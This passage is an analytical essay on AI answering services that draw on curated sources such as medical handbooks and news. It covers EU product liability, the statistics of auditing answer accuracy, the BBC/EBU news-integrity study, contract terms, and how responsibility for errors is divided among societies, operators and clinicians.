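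The operator also can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the nurse, because a third party's carelessness doesn't count against the victim. But if patients consult the service themselves and carelessly ignore something important, the court may reduce their compensation.

The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property and private data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because an AI legal assistant stated the opposite of what a court held would have to bring another kind of claim. ActuIA makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money.

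More than one company may be liable. A society that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a service is treated as the manufacturer, even if a contractor built everything. The model provider may be liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective. It has a defence if the defect in the service came from the operator's design or instructions, which would often be true when a condition is lost because the source text was split. The patient can claim the full amount from any company that is liable for the injury.

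The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Countries must pass their own laws by the same date, and some will miss it. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, as Januschewsky reports, but on 4 December the Austrian government still had only a ministry's draft. Directives don't normally bind private companies until a country has implemented them, so Austrian patients may have to wait before they can bring the new claim.

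The 1985 directive still applies to older services, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. But the law treats a product as new once an update substantially changes it. An operator that replaces its language model in 2027 might therefore bring a service launched in 2025 under the new rules, particularly if the new model makes different kinds of mistakes.

Each country's own law still governs claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while centre-right members opposed more regulation.

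### One misprint, two patients

Suppose the handbook's misprint injures two patients in Germany in 2027. One patient's nurse read 100 mg in the e-book edition, and the other's got the same figure from the society's own answering service, launched that year. The first patient has to prove that the society was careless, but the second may be able to claim without proving fault, even though the misprint was the society's only mistake and its software reported the entry accurately.

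The society's best defence is that the software worked correctly and the error was entirely in the information. If a court agrees, the two patients are in the same position. The second patient can answer that a safe dosing service should detect a tenfold error. A simple upper limit for each medicine would have caught it, and one of the language models in the altered-passage tests sometimes produced a warning that its source might be wrong. This answer is convincing for 100 mg, but it would be much less so if the handbook had printed 12 mg, a dose that no reasonable check would flag.

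One reason to treat the two patients differently is that the service encourages a nurse to act on one line without reading the entry. Another is that the society can add a safety check for all users at once. But doing so may lead a careful publisher to stay out of answering services, leaving the work to companies that know less about medicine.

The result is also odd if the society licenses the handbook to an independent operator, because the operator could be strictly liable for the society's misprint. The directive lets a company that has paid a victim recover money from others liable under the same rules, but the society isn't one of them if the handbook is only information. The operator would then need a contract or a claim under national law to recover anything.

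The operator might try to get around this by treating the handbook as part of its product. The directive counts some digital services as components if a product can't perform one of its functions without them, and gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. Since traffic data is also information, a live feed of handbook entries looks similar, so a society that supplies one could be liable for its misprint even though it would not be if it sold the same text as an e-book.

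## Whether source institutions can audit these systems

A medical society that lets an answering service use its handbook needs to know how often the answers are wrong. Complaints won't reveal this, because a nurse who never learns about the kidney rule won't know to complain. The society needs an audit, a planned check of the answers against a stated standard by someone able to report the results. Its editors know the texts better than anyone else, but their ability to do the audit depends mostly on what the operator lets them see and how many answers they can read.

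### What an audit needs

The editors have to decide before the audit what counts as an error. Checking only whether the source supports each answer would miss misprints and outdated editions, so the standard should also cover whether the entry is current and applies to the patient. It should separate errors that could injure someone from clumsy wording.

The audit questions should be a random sample of those users ask. Editors who invent questions tend to use the handbook's terms and ask about things it covers, whereas nurses misspell drug names, leave out the patient's kidney function and ask about medicines that have no entry. The operator has a record of the nurses' questions, but the society may not.

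Graders need to know the subject. A clerk who checks "100 mg once daily" against the handbook's misprinted entry will mark the answer correct. A pharmacist would probably flag the dose, provided the instructions allow graders to question the handbook.

The audit also has to lead to repairs. Someone at the operator must be required to respond by a deadline, and the editors must be able to test again afterwards.

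### How many answers the editors must read

Suppose the service answers wrongly with probability p and the editors check n randomly chosen answers. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, they can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 answers without an error, the true error rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the editors need about 3,000 clean answers. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or about three months of one pharmacist's full-time work.

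One error in the 3,000 answers raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the editors would then need roughly 4,700 answers in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the number of answers they must grade without finding an error rises from 3,000 to 3,750.

Even 0.1% is a lot of wrong answers for a popular service. At OpenEvidence's volume of queries, it would mean about 9,000 a month.

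An average can also hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of questions concern patients with poor kidney function, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them. If all 60 answers include the kidney rule, the editors can conclude only that the service drops it less than 5% of the time. The editors should therefore pick extra questions on dangerous subjects and give those questions less weight when calculating the overall rate. With 300 kidney questions and no omissions, they could lower the limit for that group to 1%.

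### Graders who disagree and answers that change

Suppose two pharmacists each read the same 1,000 answers, each marks 50 as wrong, and they agree on 94% of the answers. That sounds good, but it means they both marked only 20 of the same answers, while each marked 30 that the other accepted. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

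κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the two pharmacists disagree about an answer, a third expert usually decides. The pharmacists should also discuss some examples before they start, because many disputes are about the standard, such as whether a missing warning counts as an error.

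The same question can also get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. If a question gets a wrong answer one time in ten, an auditor who asks it once will probably miss the problem. Asking it ten times gives a 65% chance of finding the problem, and a 95% chance takes 29 attempts. Repeating a question doesn't test the rest of the handbook, so auditors also need to ask new ones.

Operators often replace the model, rewrite the instructions or rebuild the index without telling anyone outside, and each change makes the last audit less relevant. A society would need to check about 2,300 fresh answers before an update and 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. Few societies could do that every month. They could more easily keep a private list of a few hundred dangerous questions, ask all of them after every known change, and do the large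 random audit once a year.

### The broadcasters' study

BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest published audit by source institutions, which concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. In the audit, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries worked in 14 languages.

The broadcasters agreed on 30 core questions based on what their audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, every broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions. Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

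271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions without being told which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy (with a separate question on direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. They also looked for "editorialization", meaning opinions added by an assistant that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

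The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem in 81%. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers that had significant problems. The figures for facts exclude direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
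| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant factual errors, so it ranks first or last depending on the standard used. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check, typically by writing "according to" a broadcaster and then linking to a different source or giving no link. None of the other assistants made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

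Several of the errors resemble those in the handbook. Copilot answered the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT answered the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, but according to the cited article, scientists had examined only 29 of the 219, so the true figure was 25 out of 29. Omitting that condition makes a very strong finding look weak. When Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on the Georgian broadcaster's site, it concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not made one.

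Of the answers that referred to the participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. This matters to the broadcasters because 42% of British adults in a related BBC survey said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### How far to trust the results

The study probably gives a fair picture of the kinds of error, but its percentages depend on several choices, most importantly the request to use a particular broadcaster's sources. The BBC and EBU suspect that this request caused some of Gemini's false "according to" claims, with the model naming the broadcaster without using its material. Ordinary users rarely phrase questions this way, so the 72% figure may be too high for them.

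The sample is also smaller than it looks. All the core answers concern the same 30 questions, and some were much harder than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 48% on whether Trump was starting a trade war. When answers come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective sample size is

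n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If answers to the same question have an assumed correlation of 0.05, the 2,709 answers, about 90 per question, are equivalent to roughly 500 independent answers. That is still plenty to show that the problems are common.

The share of answers that broadcasters graded as having a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster graded about 120 core answers per language. If the true rate had been the same for all of them, nearly all the results would have fallen between about 36% and 54% by chance. The rest of the spread must come from differences in the assistants' performance, the available sources or the graders' strictness. The study cannot separate these because different journalists graded each set.

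Quality control mainly removed false alarms. Project teams checked whether each significant problem was supported by evidence and in the right category, but they didn't describe a similar check of the answers that journalists had passed, so the study may have missed errors. On the other hand, the graders worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome, such as CBC/Radio-Canada, which was among the media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names reduces favouritism between them but not hostility to all of them.

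The BBC had done a smaller study in December 2024, which allows a comparison over time. Significant problems fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but easier questions may explain some of it. The questions for the international study had to be set further in advance, so fewer covered fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The second round also used free versions of the assistants, while the first had used some paid ones, so the comparison may understate any real progress.

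Grading also took much longer than ten minutes. Some journalists said they needed several hours for a single answer, partly because bad links made the evidence hard to find. At two hours each, 3,000 answers would take 6,000 hours, more than three years of one person's work. Checking a dose against a handbook entry should be far faster, because the editors know where to look.

### What the companies did

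Reuters asked the companies for comment and, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2025), quoted their earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described false output as a problem they were trying to solve. Perplexity advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes, but that figure doesn't address a finding about sourcing in its ordinary free version. In these statements, no company committed to fixing a particular fault by a particular date.

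By the time the broadcasters published the study in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced the model behind free ChatGPT. All four assistants have changed a great deal since, so the percentages describe products that people no longer use. The broadcasters expected this and said they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no second international round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, when the EBU called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

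The study's most lasting product may be its companion toolkit, in which the BBC and EBU classify the errors in detail. The categories include invented links, false claims that a source has nothing on a subject, and wrong attribution of syndicated articles. Another institution could adapt the list for its own audit without inventing a standard.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact later put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and others gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

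Daily repetition reveals errors that come and go, which a single round would miss. But it can't establish a low error rate, because even a chatbot that answered all 22 questions correctly every day could have an error rate as high as 13% on other questions of the same kind. Full Fact publish the questions and model answers, which lets others check the grading but also lets companies prepare for the test. Including a few unpublished questions in each round would show whether companies had prepared.

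In tests, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false information about fake images and rumours both before and after the charity published articles on them. Publishing a correction evidently doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it.

### An institution testing its own service

The Government Digital Service had much better access when it tested its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. In January 2024 it published the findings of an early trial with about 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% of those who responded found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. The service still concluded that the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires, and reported that a few were invented.

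The difference between these findings is a good reason not to use satisfaction scores as an audit. Users can judge whether an answer is clear, but they may not be able to tell whether it is correct, since they asked because they didn't know the facts. Some also discounted the warnings about errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, so the users most likely to be misled may have been among the satisfied.

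An institution that audits its own product may be tempted to judge it leniently. Publishing an unfavourable result is some evidence that this didn't happen here. But outsiders can't calculate an error rate from satisfaction scores and a general statement about accuracy. A commercial publisher has a stronger reason to keep bad results private, so its customers should ask how many answers it checked, what standard it checked them against and what errors it found.

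### What outsiders, licensors and operators can see

| | Outsider | Licensor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' real questions | No | If the contract provides for it | Yes |
| Passages given to the model | Usually only the links | If the contract provides for it | Yes |
| Notice of changes | No | If the contract provides for it | Yes, except for changes the model provider makes silently |
| Tests with altered entries | Only through its own public pages | With the operator's help | Yes |
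| Means of getting a fault fixed | Complaint, publicity or lawsuit | Contract terms or withdrawal of the texts | Direct repair |

Outsiders may not be allowed to ask a system enough questions to audit it. When researchers tested legal assistants, one company refused them access and another banned automated queries.

In "Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that AI auditors in general need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. With only that access, they say, auditors can easily miss rare failures, can't test a system's parts separately and get little help in finding the cause of a fault. They recommend white-box access, which includes the model's parameters and internal values, and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, details of the training data and the company's own test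 results. Auditors could work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, so giving them this access need not leak the model.

A source institution can do part of an audit without access to the model. It can check whether an entry supports an answer by comparing the two texts, and such access wouldn't make an engineer a better judge of that than the entry's editor. The broadcasters found hundreds of significant errors using only the free versions of the products.

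The reply doesn't cover causes or rare failures. An editor can't tell from the answer alone which step lost the kidney rule, and each step needs a different repair. Access to the model's parameters would help editors very little, because few societies employ anyone who could analyse them, and even researchers who have them can't reliably detect when a model answers from memory. The operator's log would be far more useful if it recorded the question, the passages, the instructions and the version of each component. It contains no secrets about how the model was built, but the operator would have to remove patients' details before sharing it.

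Outsiders can also test the service with little effort by asking it about a dose on the day the editors change it, a week later and a month later. If the service still gives the old dose, either its index is out of date or the answer came from the model's training data. The broadcasters found an example by accident. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May three of the assistants still named him as the current pope in some answers. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

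### Whether a program can do the grading

The BBC and EBU acknowledge that their method relies too heavily on human graders to run regularly on a large scale. A language model can grade thousands of answers overnight, but it makes mistakes, and when real errors are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them.

If the program flags a share f of the answers, the editors can correct for its sensitivity (wrong answers caught) and specificity (right answers passed):

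true error rate = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the program flags 7% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated error rate is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%. If the specificity is really 94%, the estimate falls by almost half, to 1.3%. The editors would have to grade many correct answers by hand to measure specificity to within one percentage point.

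The rule of three also applies when a program grades the answers. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the answers it passed are wrong, people still have to read about 3,000 of them and find no errors. A grader built on the same model as the service may also have learned the same false information in training, and so accept an incorrect dose.

Automated grading is much better at finding errors than at measuring how common they are. A grading program can search 100,000 answers for suspicious ones, which pharmacists can read first. If they also read a random sample of the rest, they will learn what the program tends to miss. Checking answers against upper dose limits also helps, unless those limits come from the same misprinted text.

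### Rights to inspect and to withdraw

An institution that licenses its texts can ask for audit rights in the contract. Licences often let the owner inspect the licensee's accounts to check payments, but those accounts don't show whether the system gave the correct dose in an answer. The announcements of OpenEvidence's agreements with NEJM Group and Springer Nature don't mention any right to inspect answers, though the full contracts, which aren't public, may contain one.

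Public licences give source institutions even less power to audit. The Open Government Licence, which covers most British government guidance, lets anyone reuse the text. Reusers may not suggest that the government endorses them, but they don't have to let a department examine their systems' output.

The strongest new rules on publishers' control come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which imposed a requirement on Google's search business on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Publishers can now keep their texts out of AI features in search, and Google may not rank their pages lower for doing so. According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*,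 Google must also attribute content clearly and supply data on how users engage with publishers' material in AI features.

Google had until 3 December 2026 to offer publishers an opt-out from AI search, and three more months to add controls over single pages (CMA, *Publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The CMA's requirement covers the UK, but Google plans to offer the controls worldwide (Stan, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, 2026).

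Engagement data can show that people saw or clicked on something, but not whether the summary was right. A publisher could therefore use its new right to withdraw without knowing how often the summaries are wrong, which should guide the decision. Withdrawal can also hurt readers, because Google may answer the same question from a worse source.

Control over single pages should be more useful. If a summary keeps dropping the kidney rule, the society could withhold only that entry until Google fixes the problem. It could also withhold an entry as a crude test of whether the overview depends on it. If the overview still gives the same dose, the entry wasn't necessary, although the dose may have come from another site.

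The European Union has stronger rules on audits, but they were not designed for source institutions. Under the Digital Services Act, search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated for extra duties, including a yearly independent audit at their own expense. Google Search has been designated. The auditors check whether the company complies with the Act, including how it manages risks to public health and media pluralism. They don't grade a sample of answers for each publisher. Approved researchers can request internal data to study such risks, but they must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so a broadcaster or medical society would usually need to partner with a university. A specialised service used by a few hundred thousand clinicians is far too small for these rules to apply.

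The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. That helps operators, including a society that runs its own service. A society that only licenses its handbook to an operator has no such right, so it has to ask for a contract term that gives it the information.

The broadcasters are pressing EU and national regulators to enforce existing law on digital services and media pluralism. Voluntary access might come sooner. Full Fact quotes the head of Microsoft AI as seeing broad agreement that independent auditors should have access to companies' systems. But that remark was about safety in general, and an operator could support it while refusing to show a publisher any of its logs.

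### What each audit would find in the handbook

| Case | Outsider | Licensor with access to logs | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misprint | Only if graders question the handbook | The same | The same |
| The old edition | Yes, if graders check the date | Yes, and the log shows the old entry | Yes, and it can delete the entry |
| The dropped condition | Yes, if someone asks about such a patient | Yes, and the log shows whether the model received the rule | Yes, and it can test a repair |
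| The answer from memory | Yes, because the entry doesn't contain the dose | Yes, and the log shows that no passage did | Yes |
| The combined entries | Only if someone asks about that pair | More likely, because the log shows which pairs nurses ask about | More likely, for the same reason |

Real questions can help editors choose which combinations of entries to test. A handbook with 1,000 medicines has 499,500 possible pairs, and no society could test them all. The log might show that nurses ask about only a few thousand of these pairs, and the editors could begin with the most dangerous of those.

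If a model gives a dose from its training data and the handbook lists the same dose, an outsider comparing the two won't detect the problem until the handbook's dose changes. The operator can test for this by altering entries in a copy of the index and checking whether the model's answers change to match. A licensor could ask the operator to run this test.

More access to the system would not reveal the misprint, because the system worked correctly. Even an expert may miss it when checking answers against the handbook. The society should therefore ask pharmacists who use a different reference to check some of the answers, and treat every disagreement as a possible error in its own book.

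## How responsibility should be divided

A fair division must specify who compensates an injured patient and who is responsible for preventing the next injury. These may be different parties. The main principles lawyers and philosophers have suggested for choosing them are based on who controlled the error, who could have caught it most cheaply, who profits from the service, and what users had reason to believe.

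### Four principles

Control is the most intuitive basis for dividing responsibility. People should answer for a mistake to the extent that they could have prevented it. The society's editors control what an entry contains, while the operator controls how the software splits it, which model rewrites it and what the nurse sees on her screen.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test based on cost. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace fault with simpler rules of strict liability, which would fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". The aim is to minimise

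total cost = (injuries + precautions) + cost of spreading losses + cost of administering claims

In the earlier example, comparing an answer with the whole entry costs the operator 2 cents. A nurse paid $40 an hour needs two minutes to open the entry and read it, so her check costs $1.33, about 67 times as much. If clinicians spent two minutes on each of OpenEvidence's 9 million monthly queries, they would spend 300,000 hours a month. If both checks catch a missing kidney rule equally well, the operator should be responsible for the omission. But if the nurse never mentioned the patient's kidneys, she is the one who can look up the blood test, so the cheapest precaution is for the operator to display the rule and for the nurse to apply it.

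In real cases, nobody knows these costs exactly. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore asked, in "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts" (1972), which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For an answering service, that is usually the operator, because it has the logs and can change the software.

According to the benefit principle, whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does. A society earns subscriptions or licence fees, and OpenEvidence sells advertising on its platform (*Advertising Policy*, 2024). This is a good reason to make the companies fund the losses, but a poor guide to who could have prevented them. Nurses and patients also benefit, probably more than anyone.

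The last principle is that a party should answer for the trust it invites. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* page quotes a clinician who would trust an AI summary more because it comes "right from UpToDate—and nowhere else". A publisher that advertises this kind of trust should expect clinicians to act on it.

### Many hands

Perhaps an editor put the kidney rule under its own heading, an engineer chose short passages, a manager removed a warning to tidy the screen, and the nurse was in a hurry. None of them did anything terrible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

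Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each did. He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but someone is responsible for skipping the usual precautions at the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because officials should expect common kinds of mistake even if they can't foresee a particular one. The operator's engineers couldn't have foreseen this nurse's question, but they should know that such systems drop conditions.

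Even so, the harm is often out of proportion to anything one person did. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance who must monitor the organisation and make or recommend changes. The society could name an editor who reports every changed dose to the operator, and the operator could name an engineer who has to replace the old entry within a day. Both organisations would then know whom to ask if the service still gave the old dose a week later.

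In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees think that people conclude too quickly that nobody is responsible for a joint result. In related work, they distinguish a void, where nobody is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If a licensed service repeats the misprint, the society is responsible for the wrong figure and the operator is responsible for having no upper dose limit, and neither party's fault excuses the other.

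### The claimed responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

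A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be responsible for them.

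The argument only partly fits answering services. The language model in the handbook service can keep the same parameters until someone replaces it, without learning from nurses' questions. But those parameters came from training rather than from a programmer, so the model's individual answers are still hard to predict.

A better reply is that people can control a risk without controlling each result. A vaccine manufacturer can't tell which patient will have a severe reaction, but it can estimate how many will and decide whether to sell the vaccine. An operator that finds the kidney rule missing from 2% of relevant answers and launches anyway has accepted those errors. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

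He also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) discuss both in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, but the two don't always go together. Suppose an operator tested its service thoroughly and a new kind of error still injured someone. It might be unfair to blame anybody at the company, yet reasonable to make the company compensate the injured person, just as strict product liability already makes careful manufacturers pay.

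### The five cases under three arrangements

In every case below, the patient should be able to claim from the operator first. Finding the step that failed is slow and often inconclusive, and an injured patient is the person least able to do it. The operator can then recover money from whoever else was at fault. The table shows who should bear the final cost.

| Case | The society runs the service | The society licenses the handbook to an operator | An operator uses the handbook without an agreement |
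|---|---|---|---|
| The misprint | The society, because it printed the figure and could have set a dose limit | Both: the society for the figure, the operator for the missing dose limit | Mainly the operator, because it chose to rely on the text and the society earns nothing from the service |
| The old edition | The society, because it knew the dose had changed and controls the index | The operator if the society had told it about the new edition, otherwise the society | The operator, because it could have checked the date |
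| The dropped condition | The society, because it can compare each answer with the entry | The operator, because its system lost the rule and a cheap check would have found it | The operator, because it lost the rule and the society invited nobody to rely on the answer |
| The answer from memory | The society, because it chose the model and can test it with altered entries | The operator, because it chose the model and the society can't run that test alone | The operator, which has also put the society's name on a dose the society never published |
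| The combined entries | The society, because its editors know which medicines interact | The operator, unless the society left a known interaction out of the texts it supplied | The operator, because it combined texts that nobody had prepared for this use |

The principles are consistent with each other throughout the column where the society runs the service, because one organisation wrote the texts, controls the software, collects the fees and puts its name on the screen. They are also mostly consistent when there is no agreement, because the society then doesn't control the service, earn income from it or help advertise it.

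I am least sure how to divide responsibility for the misprint in the last column. The society made the error, and the same entry could have misled a reader who never used the service. If the handbook is free online, its editors should expect many people to use it, and the society could reasonably be asked to pay part of the cost. I would still put most of the cost on the operator, because a publisher can't prepare for every way other people's software might use its pages. In any case, the society should correct the entry promptly.

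Neither the model provider nor the nurse appears in the table, but each should sometimes share the cost. The model provider should contribute when it hides a known weakness or changes a model without notice, since the operator can't guard against a fault it has no way to discover. Otherwise the provider shouldn't have to contribute, because the operator chose the model and could have tested it. The nurse should answer for ignoring a warning on the screen. She also has a chance to catch the misprint, because counting out ten tablets for one dose should make her suspicious.

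### When a licensor lends its name

The principles conflict most when a licensor lets an operator advertise the licensor's name but has no right to see the logs. Suppose the service leaves the kidney rule out of an answer that carries the society's logo. The operator had control and could have checked the answer most easily, but nurses relied on the society's name, and both organisations made money.

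When the society signed the licence, it could have asked for test results, access to logs and the right to withdraw its logo. This weakens its defence that it couldn't have known about the error, even if that was true on the day the patient was injured. A small society may be too weak to get such terms, but it can still license the text and keep its logo off the service.

A sensible division would make the operator responsible for what the system says and the society responsible only for its recommendation, like *Good Housekeeping* with its seal. A society that recommended the service without testing it should therefore contribute to the loss. Basing its share on its licence fee would be rough but easy to calculate. If the operator earns $10 million a year from the service and pays the society $1 million of it, the society would bear 10% of the loss.

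This should not apply to an ordinary citation. Nurses need to know which handbook an answer cites, and if societies had to pay whenever a service named them, they would demand that operators remove the links.

### What the parties have agreed

The operators' own contracts divide responsibility very differently. The comparison below uses four sets of terms: UpToDate's terms for professional users (2025); DynaMed's *Terms of Use* (2025), which cover a rival medical reference and its assistant, Dyna AI; LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026); and OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025). To indemnify someone is to cover their losses and legal costs when a third party makes a claim.

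| Service | What the user must do | Most the operator agrees to pay | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpToDate Expert AI | Review the outputs and use professional judgement | A year's fees or $100, whichever is more | Any that UpToDate gives in a hospital's contract exclude AI answers |
| Dyna AI (DynaMed) | Have a person check an answer's accuracy before relying on it | Nothing, where the law allows this | The user indemnifies DynaMed and its licensors; any indemnity from DynaMed excludes AI answers |
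| LexisNexis AI services | Verify any information | Direct losses or a year's fees, whichever is less | LexisNexis covers intellectual-property claims |
| OpenEvidence | Take sole responsibility for evaluating the information | $100 | The user indemnifies OpenEvidence and its licensors |

A patient hasn't signed any of these contracts and can sue regardless of the limits. But if a patient sued OpenEvidence over a wrong dose, the company could use an indemnity clause to ask the doctor who used the service to pay its legal fees and any damages. Courts might refuse to enforce the clause, especially if the company had been careless. If they did enforce it, the person with the least control over the software would pay.

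Suppliers further up the chain make similar arrangements. Anthropic's 2025 standard commercial terms require business customers to judge whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and need human review, and to tell their users to check factual claims independently. Anthropic agrees to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but not against a patient's claim over a wrong dose. OpenEvidence's terms for businesses that build on its service make the customer responsible for everything end users do through the customer's account. Each company passes the risk to the next, and it ends with the clinician, who cannot pass it on.

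Licensors protect themselves too. UpToDate's *Developer Portal and Content Browser License Agreement* (2026) requires developers who build on its content to indemnify it against claims about their products. That is reasonable when the developer's software caused the error, but less so when the error is a misprint in UpToDate itself. The publishers of the British National Formulary (BNF), a medicines handbook, accept more responsibility. DynaMed, whose products contain BNF information, reprints the BNF disclaimer, which doesn't exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, though British law wouldn't let the publishers exclude it anyway.

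Some clauses also make errors harder to find. UpToDate forbids users to disclose the results of using the service, including its AI answers, so a nurse who posted a wrong answer to warn colleagues elsewhere would apparently break the agreement. Rival medical services restrict comparative testing in their terms, so Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues at UpToDate compared its Expert AI only with general-purpose models in *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* (2026).

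Contracts can at least show users where to complain. Luminance's *AI and Legal Disclaimer* tells lawyers who use the LexisNexis assistant Protégé inside Luminance's software that Protégé's outputs are "provided solely by LexisNexis". However, LexisNexis promises little if an answer is wrong.

### Trusted sources and unreviewed answers

A company can advertise a source as trusted and warn that nobody has reviewed the answers drawn from it without contradicting itself. DynaMed's terms make this distinction clearly, stating that licensed medical professionals have reviewed its information "except for Output", meaning the AI's answers. This helps a clinician decide how far to trust an answer.

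The problem starts when advertising extends trust in the curated source to the AI's answers. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the future of clinical knowledge* says that clinical AI tools "reflect the judgment and integrity of their makers". Dardas and colleagues write that UpToDate's 30-year responsibility for its content now "extends to AI-generated answers". Yet UpToDate's terms exclude those answers from the warranties it gives hospitals, which a manager who had read only the advertising would not expect.

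UpToDate's terms also vary by country. In the United States, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Qatar and South Korea, clinicians may use Expert AI when treating patients. Everywhere else, the December 2025 terms call it an "experimental pilot" and prohibit its use in patient care. A ban like this can be honest if the company enforces it and doesn't advertise the service for patient care where it is banned.

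The company seems to take testing seriously. Dardas and colleagues tested 15,681 claims from answers to 1,066 queries and found that 608, or 3.9%, might have come from the model's own knowledge. Their test wrongly flags about 1% to 4% of claims, so the true share could be anywhere from near zero to about 3%. At 3%, an average answer would contain 0.4 such claims, some of them correct. They also report that 99.9% of the points they assessed were "clinically aligned", but they count omissions separately. They say that two general-purpose models did worse on omissions, but they don't publish Expert AI's own omission rate, which is the figure that matters when an answer leaves out a kidney rule.

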